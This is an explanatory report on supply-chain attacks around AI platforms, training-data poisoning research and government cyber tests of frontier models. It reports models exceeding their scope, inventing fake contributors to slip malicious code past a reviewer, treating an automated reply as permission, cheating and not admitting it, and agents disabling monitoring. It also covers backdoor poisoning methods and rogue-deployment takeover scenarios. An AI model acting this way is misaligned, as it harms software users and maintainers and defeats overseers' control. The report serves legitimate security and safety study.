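The GitHub campaign was far larger. According to *Атака вышла за пределы GitHub*, a Russian news report on an investigation by the security company Aikido, attackers used 4,833 stolen accounts to put malicious changes into 8,093 repositories between 10 and 12 November 2026. They first tested what the stolen tokens could do by opening 61,879 pull requests that added a small file of notes. They then altered an existing build workflow in 7,309 repositories, and in most of the others they added a script that ran during installation.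 The malicious code looked for cloud passwords, access tokens and keys to services including OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face.

Despite their number, the test requests all had the same title and purpose, which suggests a simple script rather than a swarm of agents. The prt-scan attacker, by contrast, tailored code to each project. Aikido's findings, as the article reports them, include nothing about AI carrying out the attack. Volume is generally a poor sign of AI, because near-identical packages are easy to produce with ordinary automation. AWS found more than 150,000 malicious packages in one earlier campaign to farm reward tokens.

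The attackers also cleaned up quickly. In one project they added a malicious file at 14:01 UTC and removed it by 14:05, and in another they reversed their changes after about 50 seconds. A maintainer who checks only the current state of a project would find nothing wrong. The count covers only public repositories and their main branches, so the real total may be higher.

On 17 November, someone published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's Python toolkit for building AI agents. The code stole cloud credentials and tried to obtain new ones, while the package kept working normally, which made the theft harder to notice. Endor Labs' *agent-framework compromised* reports that the company's systems detected both versions within three minutes. The first appeared at 20:35 UTC and had gone from the index by 21:13. After PyPI quarantined it, the attacker uploaded the second, with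 a small change that made the malicious code harder to spot. According to Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework*, none of the companies that analysed the attack explained how the attacker got publishing rights. Their findings, as reported there, don't mention AI. The quick second upload doesn't show that AI was used, since a person could easily have had that version ready.

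Fast detection matters only if someone acts on it. Agent-framework has about 192,500 downloads a month, or roughly 4.5 a minute, so 38 minutes would allow about 170 downloads if they came evenly and all fetched the newest version. StepSecurity flagged Cline's malicious version after 14 minutes, but it stayed up for almost eight hours. If its 4,000 downloads came evenly, about 97% of them happened after the warning was available.

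The wave also has a good explanation that doesn't involve AI. Each attack yields access tokens that enable the next, and attackers can reuse the same malware. AI may well have helped write some of that malware, since criminals are known to use it for that, and such help would often leave no trace in the code. But the two package attacks with good evidence of AI involvement, Nx and Cline, involved the victims' own AI tools.

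## What could an intruder do to the datasets and models themselves?

A stolen token for a dataset platform gives a thief more options than a stolen npm token does. With write access, the thief can add a file that runs malicious code when opened, or alter training data so that models trained on it misbehave. A thief who can only read private data can copy it, which changes nothing on the platform and is easy to miss.

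### Files that run code when opened

Opening a shared model can run an attacker's code, even though a model is mostly numbers. Many models come in a format based on pickle, Python's general tool for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and those instructions can call almost any function on the computer that opens it. If an attacker adds a call to their own program, the computer may run it while loading the model, before anyone has used the model.

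Safetensors, a format Hugging Face developed, stores only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so the software that opens the file copies the numbers into memory without following any instructions. Formats without instructions can still be unsafe if the software that reads them is careless, as OpenAI's agents showed at Hugging Face with HDF5, a scientific data format.

A safe file format protects only the files that use it. Models and datasets often come with loading scripts, which can do anything the user can when run. Software can ask for permission before running them, but people who want the model or dataset to work will often agree.

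### The fake OpenAI repository

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a May 2026 attack that used a repository imitating Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI release. The attackers copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script from the repository, so they didn't need a malicious model file.

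The script printed fake training output to look genuine, then fetched instructions from a public website, where the attackers could change them without editing the repository. On Windows, it installed a program that stole saved passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. On Macs and Linux machines, it failed silently.

The repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, says these numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, such as a first name, a last name and three digits.

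As with the Cline release, the download count doesn't show how many people were affected. Here it also doesn't show how many of them ran the script or used Windows. If, hypothetically, 99% of the 244,000 downloads were fake, half the real ones were on Windows, and half of those users ran the script, the attackers would have infected 610 computers. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* reports that 244,000 users executed the malware and attributes the estimate to HiddenLayer, but HiddenLayer's own report doesn't contain it.

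The inflated numbers probably still helped the attackers by putting the repository where real users would see it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories with a nearly identical script under another account, several of them named after popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. HiddenLayer doesn't attribute any part of the campaign to AI, and ordinary software can create accounts and click "like".

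### How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

Most language models are first pretrained on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that outsiders could alter such collections. Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, and each user downloads the content separately. An attacker could buy expired domains on the list and put new content there, for little more than the price of the domains. This requires no break-in, and the dataset's page on the platform would look the same as before.

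The team also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that this would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common pretraining dataset.

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models would then be harder to poison, because they train on more text and the attacker would need more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues, mainly from AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training, and the larger ones received proportionally more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained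 each combination three times.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a string of random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise. They measured success by how much less predictable the model's text became after the trigger. An increase of 50 on their scale meant the text had visibly broken down.

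With 100 documents the attack failed. With 250 it worked at every size, with increases above 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens:

| | 600-million-parameter model | 13-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | 0.0035%, or one token in about 29,000 | 0.00016%, or one token in about 619,000 |
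| Poisoned documents needed to reach 0.1% | About 7,100 | About 155,000 |

The poison was about 22 times more diluted in the larger model but worked just as well. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to particular tasks. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

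The study didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Producing gibberish is also simple to learn, and the models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result doesn't prove 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data.

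### From gibberish to running commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program whenever it saw the trigger. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poisoned, and then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands.

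The best trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could appear naturally on Anthropic's computers, so the attacker wouldn't need to plant anything there. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest.

Allowing 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is on any single occasion. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of only about 8% per try would give a 92.7% chance of success over 32 tries. But an agent in daily use may come across the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. A rare string of symbols, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, worked on only 10.5% of prompts.

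The attack also used about 240 times as much poison as the gibberish experiment. It poisoned 0.1% of the text, or 100 million tokens, while Souly's team needed only 420,000. When Hu and colleagues cut the share to 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens, the largest agent's success rate was still above zero, but the effect was much weaker than a reliable backdoor.

An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the poisoned documents, drawing on 10,000 topics and up to 50 styles, such as forum answers and repair notes. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose usually worked better than imitation conversations. They are also harder to filter out because they have no common format. People would need a very long time to write this much varied text.

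An attacker would still have to get the documents into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would get into training data, using simulated comments to avoid harming real sites. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. About 72% of planted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that remove poor or unsuitable pages. Together, these rates imply that a planted comment would reach the training data from about 0.13% of pages.

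At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, only about 6,300 of them with a comment section, to get 250 comments into the data. An automated program could do this. But 250 comments might not be enough to plant a backdoor, because the comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens.

Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a rival. After further training on clean data, the smallest model kept about 40% of the bias, while models about ten times larger kept less than 15%. Hu's team found the opposite trend, with larger models more likely to run the attacker's command. The two teams planted different behaviours and used different clean training. Their largest models had 1.3 billion and 4 billion parameters, so neither result shows whether very large models are more or less vulnerable.

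### Why fine-tuning datasets are easier targets

An intruder on a dataset platform could have a larger effect with fewer changes by altering a fine-tuning dataset, which is usually far smaller than a pretraining collection. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), the researchers fine-tuned models on 24,500 examples, including 4,500 that taught the models to refuse harmful requests. They poisoned 90 of those 4,500 examples (2%). The models then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, and almost none that didn't.

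An intruder who stole the right token could make 90 such changes in one upload. Diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data may not solve the problem, and *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that it can even strengthen the poison's effect.

These are still laboratory results. An attacker would also need a developer to choose the altered dataset and train on it without checking the changes. Even then, later safety training might weaken the backdoor.

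### What copying private data can do

Copying leaves the original intact, but the owner can't undo it. This matters especially for tests like those OpenAI's agents were trying to get, because a test loses much of its value once its answers leak. If somebody trained models on the copies that the agents left in public datasets, those models could do well on the tests because they had seen the answers.

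Stolen credentials could also lead to tampering. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a summary of the two companies' accounts, reports that Hugging Face blocked 84 attempts to use its stores of credentials and keys. The agents still opened one entry that contained 136 keys. Until Hugging Face cancelled those keys, anyone with a copy might have been able to return and make changes.

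### Has an AI agent altered public data?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent altering a dataset or model that other people rely on. The closest case is the July intrusion, when the agents held 14 users' tokens with write access and used public datasets for storage. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with public content.

According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company's later timeline reports no unauthorised change to a build workflow and no changes made to its databases from the machines it examined. This is good evidence about what happened, but it can't cover machines or records that nobody examined.

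It is much weaker evidence that Hugging Face's defences would have prevented tampering. The agents were trying to pass a test, so they had little reason to poison anyone's training data. A hostile intruder with the same tokens could have changed the token owners' public datasets without breaking into the company's servers.

Comparing versions offers the best chance of detecting such a change. An owner who notices an unexpected entry in the dataset's history on the Hub can see which files or rows changed. A user who saved the dataset's cryptographic fingerprint would find that it no longer matched. But a change made with a stolen token would appear under the owner's name, so the platform might not detect it unless the login came from an unusual place or the owner complained.

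Reading rows at random works much less well. Someone who read 100 random rows of the fine-tuning set with 90 poisoned examples would have about a 31% chance of seeing at least one. With 250 poisoned documents hidden in the 13-billion-parameter model's training text, someone who read 10,000 documents of similar length would have about a 1.6% chance. The reader would also have to recognise the poison, which is easy if it is random gibberish but not if it is a plausible repair note.

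Testing the finished model may not reveal the poisoning either. Hu's poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on ordinary ability tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The poisoned models almost never produced the malicious command on prompts without the trigger, so a tester who didn't guess the trigger would probably see nothing wrong.

Version history doesn't help if an attacker poisons a dataset before uploading it, because there is no clean earlier version to compare it with.

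## How well do current models carry out such attacks in tests?

Tests can compare different models in the same situation, which is impossible with a real incident such as the Hugging Face intrusion. Some tests measure whether a model can carry out an attack when told to, which matters if a criminal launches the agent. Others measure how often a model attacks something outside its task, which matters for attacks that nobody intended.

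### Zero Energy: a hardened network with no planted weakness

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated network for testing attacks). The range imitates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. AISI's earlier ranges contained weaknesses for the models to find. Zero Energy tests whether a model can discover a route that nobody planted, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

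Each model started on a machine connected to the network, without any passwords for it. It had to obtain a reusable administrator credential from the research department's systems without hints from AISI. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve the range.

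Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row don't mean that the model never fails, since a model that succeeded 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of such a streak.

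Before Zero Energy, the best evidence that agents could move through an unfamiliar network was a single intrusion at Hugging Face. Zero Energy adds 23 successful runs under controlled conditions. Companies that publish software often keep build systems and publishing tokens on internal networks, so an intruder with administrator control could change what their customers install. But AISI only asked models to obtain one credential and didn't test whether they could find a build system and tamper with it unnoticed.

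A mistake in the router's setup also put the models further inside the network than AISI had intended. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise", as quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the models could break in from outside. It is more relevant to supply-chain attacks, because a malicious package also gives the attacker a start inside the victim's network. An attacker using a real package might even start from a better position than the models, which had no login credentials, since a package usually runs with a developer's own access.

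AISI ran the models without their cyber safeguards and turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials. The machines also lacked recent security updates. The network was small, had no real users and didn't use cloud services, which most organisations rely on. AISI nevertheless regards the results as a minimum, because a larger budget, better tools or a human helper might improve them.

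### Supply-chain attacks that nobody requested

On 28 September 2026, AISI published a simulation that tested a model's inclination to attack. AISI had given GPT-6 Astra a security test before the model's release, with no internet connection and with the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests turned off. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* describes an attack in which the model received a summary of earlier failed attempts, then proposed attacking targets outside the test's scope. It chose a piece of third-party software, wrote malicious code for it, and invented several people. It used their names to send harmless contributions and post supportive comments until the project's simulated reviewer accepted the malicious code.

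Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra carried a supply-chain attack through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did. Some of GPT-6 Astra's fake accounts argued against accurate security reviews. Jia Tan's attack on XZ Utils used much the same approach but took more than two years.

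AISI then narrowed the instructions to allow work only on listed local systems. Even so, GPT-6 Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. It often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. The older models never asked. A person could have refused the request, but no one is there to do so when an agent works unattended. The vague reply may also have raised the attack rate.

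AISI's main concern about the results is that the model may have realised that the environment was simulated. This could raise or lower the attack rate, since a model might attack more freely if it thinks nobody can get hurt, or behave better if it suspects a test. AISI thinks the model could possibly attempt such attacks outside a simulation. A real reviewer might be harder to fool, like the maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code in July.

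### Being able to attack and being inclined to

The 29.2% figure combines how often the model tried to attack and how often its attempts worked. Suppose one model attempts an unrequested attack in 30% of runs and always succeeds, while another attempts one in every run and succeeds 30% of the time. Both would score 30%, but the first would be more dangerous if a criminal told it to attack, and the second would become much more dangerous if its skills improved.

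GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it made few attempts, since it can complete other long attacks when told to. The score therefore doesn't show that it couldn't carry out a supply-chain attack.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra are much more favourable. In one of its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Socket notes that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less favourable outside findings, although the system card described them. OpenAI also reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work.

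These results can all be right because the rate depends heavily on the situation. AISI drew on earlier incidents to design its simulation, so it was looking for a failure that models had already shown. On 9 September, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledging that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. The update also clarified which tests OpenAI had built after training the model. This matters because a model may behave well in situations that resemble its training and badly in others.

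GPT-5.6 Sol's results depend heavily on the test. It went out of bounds in 48% of cases in OpenAI's scope test but completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in only 6.3% of AISI's simulations. In July, AISI also checked its cyber tests for cheating, which it defines as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to achieve the goal. Sol's rate was 12.6%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Every model AISI checked tried to cheat at least some of the time. AISI adds that the models didn't reliably admit it when asked and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning, so developers can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

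### OpenAI's Critical rating

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. OpenAI based the rating partly on two demonstrations against hardened software. In one, Astra built an attack that escaped a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. In the other, it found several flaws in an operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

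If Mira's browser had such flaws, opening one file could expose her publishing token. Most of the supply-chain attacks described so far didn't need zero-days, because the attackers used leaked tokens or exploited careless build workflows. Zero-days matter more against well-defended projects and software that many companies share, such as the package cache in which OpenAI's agents found flaws.

The rating affects who may use Astra's full abilities. OpenAI says that, both during development and before deployment, it needs safeguards that stop malicious people from using the model to attack hardened systems and stop the model from acting without authorisation. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. For the general release, OpenAI gave Astra to a limited number of organisations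 first and planned to open it to paying ChatGPT users and outside developers within days. Most customers can therefore use the model only with its safeguards in place, while AISI's results show what it can do without them.

OpenAI rated its own model, but outsiders have found similar gains. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw or set route. Astra did substantially better than the comparison model on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the "Elite" category. OpenAI has also given GPT-6.2 Astra the Critical rating.

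### The 32-step range and the longer trend

Before Zero Energy, AISI's best-known range was The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. It has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder reported that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 were nearly completing the whole simulation.

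GPT-5.5's measured success rate of 20% comes from only ten attempts, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If the attack's 32 steps were equally difficult and independent, a model would have to succeed at each one about 95% of the time to finish 20% of its runs (0.95³² ≈ 19%).

AISI also estimates a cyber time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes human experts. At 80% reliability, the model completes tasks of that length four times out of five. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, then shortened this to 4.7 months in February 2026, counting from late 2024. The horizon would grow about 2.8 times a year at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second.

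Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. The two Astra models have probably exceeded it by even more, since CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that progress outpaced AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them throughout 2026.

The trend also depends on how many tokens a test allows. AISI's estimate assumed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, while GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million. AISI has found that raising such limits changes both the measured ability and how fast the leading models appear to improve. The horizon counts only an expert's working time. Most of the XZ attack consisted of waiting to gain a maintainer's trust, so an agent with a longer horizon wouldn't necessarily be better at that kind of attack.

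### Turning a known flaw into an attack

ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI's agents were taking in July, measures a narrower skill. Each task supplies the flaw, so the score shows how well a model can exploit flaws, not how well it can find new ones. Of the 898 tasks, 520 come from 161 projects, including FFmpeg, a video tool, and OpenSSL, an encryption library. Many other programs contain such code, and an old flaw remains useful to attackers until every program that contains it has been updated.

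Wang and colleagues published these scores in May 2026. They ran the tests with standard defences and the models' safeguards turned off. The last column is the estimated cost of the whole benchmark divided by the number of tasks solved, so it includes the cost of failures.

| Model | Tasks solved in two hours each | Average cost per task | Cost per working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 (17.5%) | Not given | Not given |
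| GPT-5.5 | 120 (13.4%) | $34.55 | About $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 (6.0%) | $25.43 | About $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 (1.7%) | $21.76 | About $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 (1.3%) | $9.02 | About $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (0.8%) | $3.40 | About $436 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 (0.4%) | $6.39 | About $1,435 |

Among models with published costs, GPT-5.5 cost the most per task but the least per working exploit. Opus 4.7 averaged about 14 minutes per task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6, so its low score may partly reflect stopping early. Mythos Preview did better overall than GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.5 solved more of the Linux kernel tasks (22 against 12). Success rates fell substantially, but not to zero, when the standard defences were turned back on.

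These scores are now out of date. In its review after the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI found only 198 tasks that no model had ever solved, leaving 700 that at least one had. The 700 can't be compared directly with the 157, though, because OpenAI's agents had far more time and OpenAI accepted any correct flag. GPT-6 Astra also scored 100%, according to its developer, on ExploitBench, a separate benchmark with a similar name, so that test can't measure any further improvement.

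### How far behind are open-weight models?

The strongest models run on their developers' servers, where the developers can filter requests and ban users. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without monitoring, and its refusals are often easy to remove. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025.

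The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from ranges such as The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI trusts the range results less because it has only a few ranges. It also didn't adapt its setup to the open models, so the gap may be slightly smaller than it measured.

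If the same gap applied to GPT-6 Astra, an open model would match it between January and April 2027. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, expects open-weight models to reach this capability sometime in 2027, Diario TI reports. AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that closed ones made in April. In another July test, AISI and its American counterpart found that the open-weight model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed US models.

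Open models are also cheaper. AISI estimated that a range run of 100 million tokens cost $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others on The Last Ones, and cheap attempts don't help when a model can't get past a step. But the low price makes it practical to try attacking thousands of small projects with simple workflow mistakes, which takes much less skill.

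### Defenders, noise and cost

None of these tests shows whether a model could avoid being caught. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI responded to what it detected. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Haigh's conclusion that the results don't "provide evidence that a model could evade a capable security operations team".

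The published times still help to show what defenders could do. If defenders had a 10% chance each hour (a made-up figure) of noticing the intruder and shutting it out, GPT-6 Astra would have about a 1% chance of lasting its median time of 42.6 hours. GPT-6.2 Astra would have about a 20% chance of lasting 15.4 hours, and about 57% at the speed of its fastest run. Both models succeeded in every completed test run, but the faster one would do much better against live defenders. A model might also have to work more slowly to avoid notice.

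The published costs cover only the use of the model. A real attacker would also need servers, accounts and a way into the target network, and the GTG-1002 operators spent much of their effort building the program that directed Claude. The attacker would have to pay for failed attempts too. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded against one real network in 20 and every run cost $168, each success would cost about $3,360.

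## How serious do experts think the threat is, and where do they disagree?

Security experts mostly agree that the Hugging Face intrusion matters, but they disagree about what it proves. OpenAI's agents broke in without anyone intending it, and the models that beat AISI's hardest range faced no live defenders. Any prediction of how a deliberate attacker would do against an alert company is therefore an extrapolation from cases like these.

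### A new threat, or old weaknesses used faster?

Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the intrusion a turning point because it was the first cyberattack that AI conceived, designed and carried out. Speakers at the Black Hat conference called it a "watershed moment", according to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or that attackers can only attend to a few things at once. Agents can pass discoveries to one another and combine weaknesses that look harmless separately.

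The same report states that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". This is compatible with the earlier statement, which is about who does the work, because an agent still has to find a credential, get its code running and reach a more valuable machine. Giving each machine only the access it needs makes these steps harder for both agents and people.

Incident responders mostly stress that the attack techniques are familiar. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* concludes that "the techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not". Cardiet (2026), in *An autonomous AI agent compromised Hugging Face*, similarly describes well-known methods "run without fatigue".

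The SANS Internet Storm Center also advised readers to treat OpenAI's story as marketing until somebody corroborated it. The AI critic Gary Marcus was suspicious too. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, he calls the result "kind of an upper bound" because OpenAI had turned the guardrails off, though he accepts that such models put serious pressure on cybersecurity. Later evidence has mostly settled whether the attack happened as described. Hugging Face reconstructed it from its own logs, the security company CrowdStrike checked key findings for OpenAI, and METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' transcripts.

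The word "mundane" also understates what the agents did. They found previously unknown flaws in the package cache and in Hugging Face's dataset software, so a company that had fixed every known weakness could still have been vulnerable. But a small project like Mira's would usually be compromised through something simpler, such as a leaked token. For her, the main change is that looking for such a weakness is now worth an attacker's effort.

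### Will criminals soon do the same?

OpenAI expects criminals to refine groups of agents and use them to attack companies. It calls this "a credible near-term threat" and predicts attacks more sophisticated than the one its own agents carried out. It gives no example of a criminal group that has already done this, and it sells AI that defenders would use in response.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert, thinks plenty of other models could have done what OpenAI's did. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026), he argues that a good harness can make up for a weaker model. He cites the Czech company Aisle, which used a smaller, cheaper model to reproduce Claude Mythos's results in finding software flaws. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), he predicts that people will pass such models around like the ready-made hacking tools that beginners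 use.

But finding flaws is only one part of an intrusion, and in AISI's tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. Schneier says the American companies' lead is "only a few months", so he and AISI roughly agree on timing. The remaining disagreement is about whether a lead that short is worth having.

Criminals lack three things that OpenAI's agents had. The first is a strong model with its safeguards turned off. Criminals can download an open-weight model, though it will lag behind the best models, or they can deceive a commercial one, as GTG-1002 did by claiming to be professional security testers.

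The second is money for computing. AISI paid about $46 for 100 million tokens with GLM-5.2. If 700 agents each used that many, they would cost about $32,000, which a successful ransomware group could easily afford. But those 700 were among tens of thousands of agents in OpenAI's tests. Running 20,000 at the same price would cost $920,000, and a weaker model might still fail.

The third is indifference to being caught. OpenAI's agents left working credentials in public repositories and had no fear of arrest. Such carelessness would ruin a spy's plan to stay hidden for a year, but it wouldn't stop a thief who wants Mira's publishing token, because a bad release takes only minutes and the attack would be noticed too late to prevent it.

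Criminals already have millions of leaked tokens and free programs for directing agents. They can also tell their agents what to attack, whereas OpenAI's agents had to guess that Hugging Face was worth attacking. Jake Moore of the security company ESET, quoted in ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'*, expects more attacks on AI platforms because developers often trust the components they find there too quickly.

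Smaller automated attacks on developers, such as the prt-scan campaign, have already happened. A criminal version of the July operation is more speculative but looks plausible during 2027 if open-weight models continue to trail closed models by the same margin.

### Is AI slipping out of control?

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, gave one of the starkest assessments and stressed that it was her own. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She based this on the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their projects and their attempts to deceive.

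Cotra thinks another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model that keep running inside an AI company outside its control. In late August 2026 she expected leading models to be capable of this within about six months. Such agents might then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more work to AI, the agents could gain control of the company, and governments that depended on the same models would be at risk too.

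One reader objected to her estimate by listing possible routes to a takeover, from a robot coup to a biological weapon, and arguing that most wouldn't be available within six months. But the estimate covers only the first step. A stronger objection is that "50% of the way" assumes we know how far there is to go. Each later step requires people to miss or ignore what the agents are doing, and the July agents were caught within days of breaking in.

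Another objection is that the agents were only trying very hard to finish their tasks, and found cooperation and concealment useful. Cotra describes behaviour that doesn't quite fit this explanation. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others, and several ended their runs early as a result. That suggests they cared about more than their own scores, but it is far from evidence that they wanted power.

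OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" and found little sign that the agents tried to fool human reviewers instead of automated graders. Cotra replies that people might read the same falsified records, and that the agents could easily have targeted humans. The "outlier" description has also become harder to defend because Anthropic and AISI have reported agents attacking outsiders in quite different tests. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in early October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring.

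Others blame people. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) quotes a description of the case as "human hubris, not rogue AI". OpenAI did turn off the filters, and its staff let a suspicious test continue in June. These mistakes explain how the agents got the chance to attack, but not why about 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board took it.

Schneier argues that human goals are always underspecified, and that the model "didn't understand the difference" between solving the test and stealing the solution. But many agents wrote in their transcripts that they were going beyond what they were allowed to do, so misunderstanding can't be the whole cause. Better instructions would still help, since an explicit ban stopped Claude in Anthropic's replays.

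### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

The British government's 2026 assessments mainly cover what AI can do for attackers. The NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient, and AISI has shown that leading models can take over a hardened network when nobody responds to the attack. Neither assessment shows whether attackers or defenders would win if both used AI.

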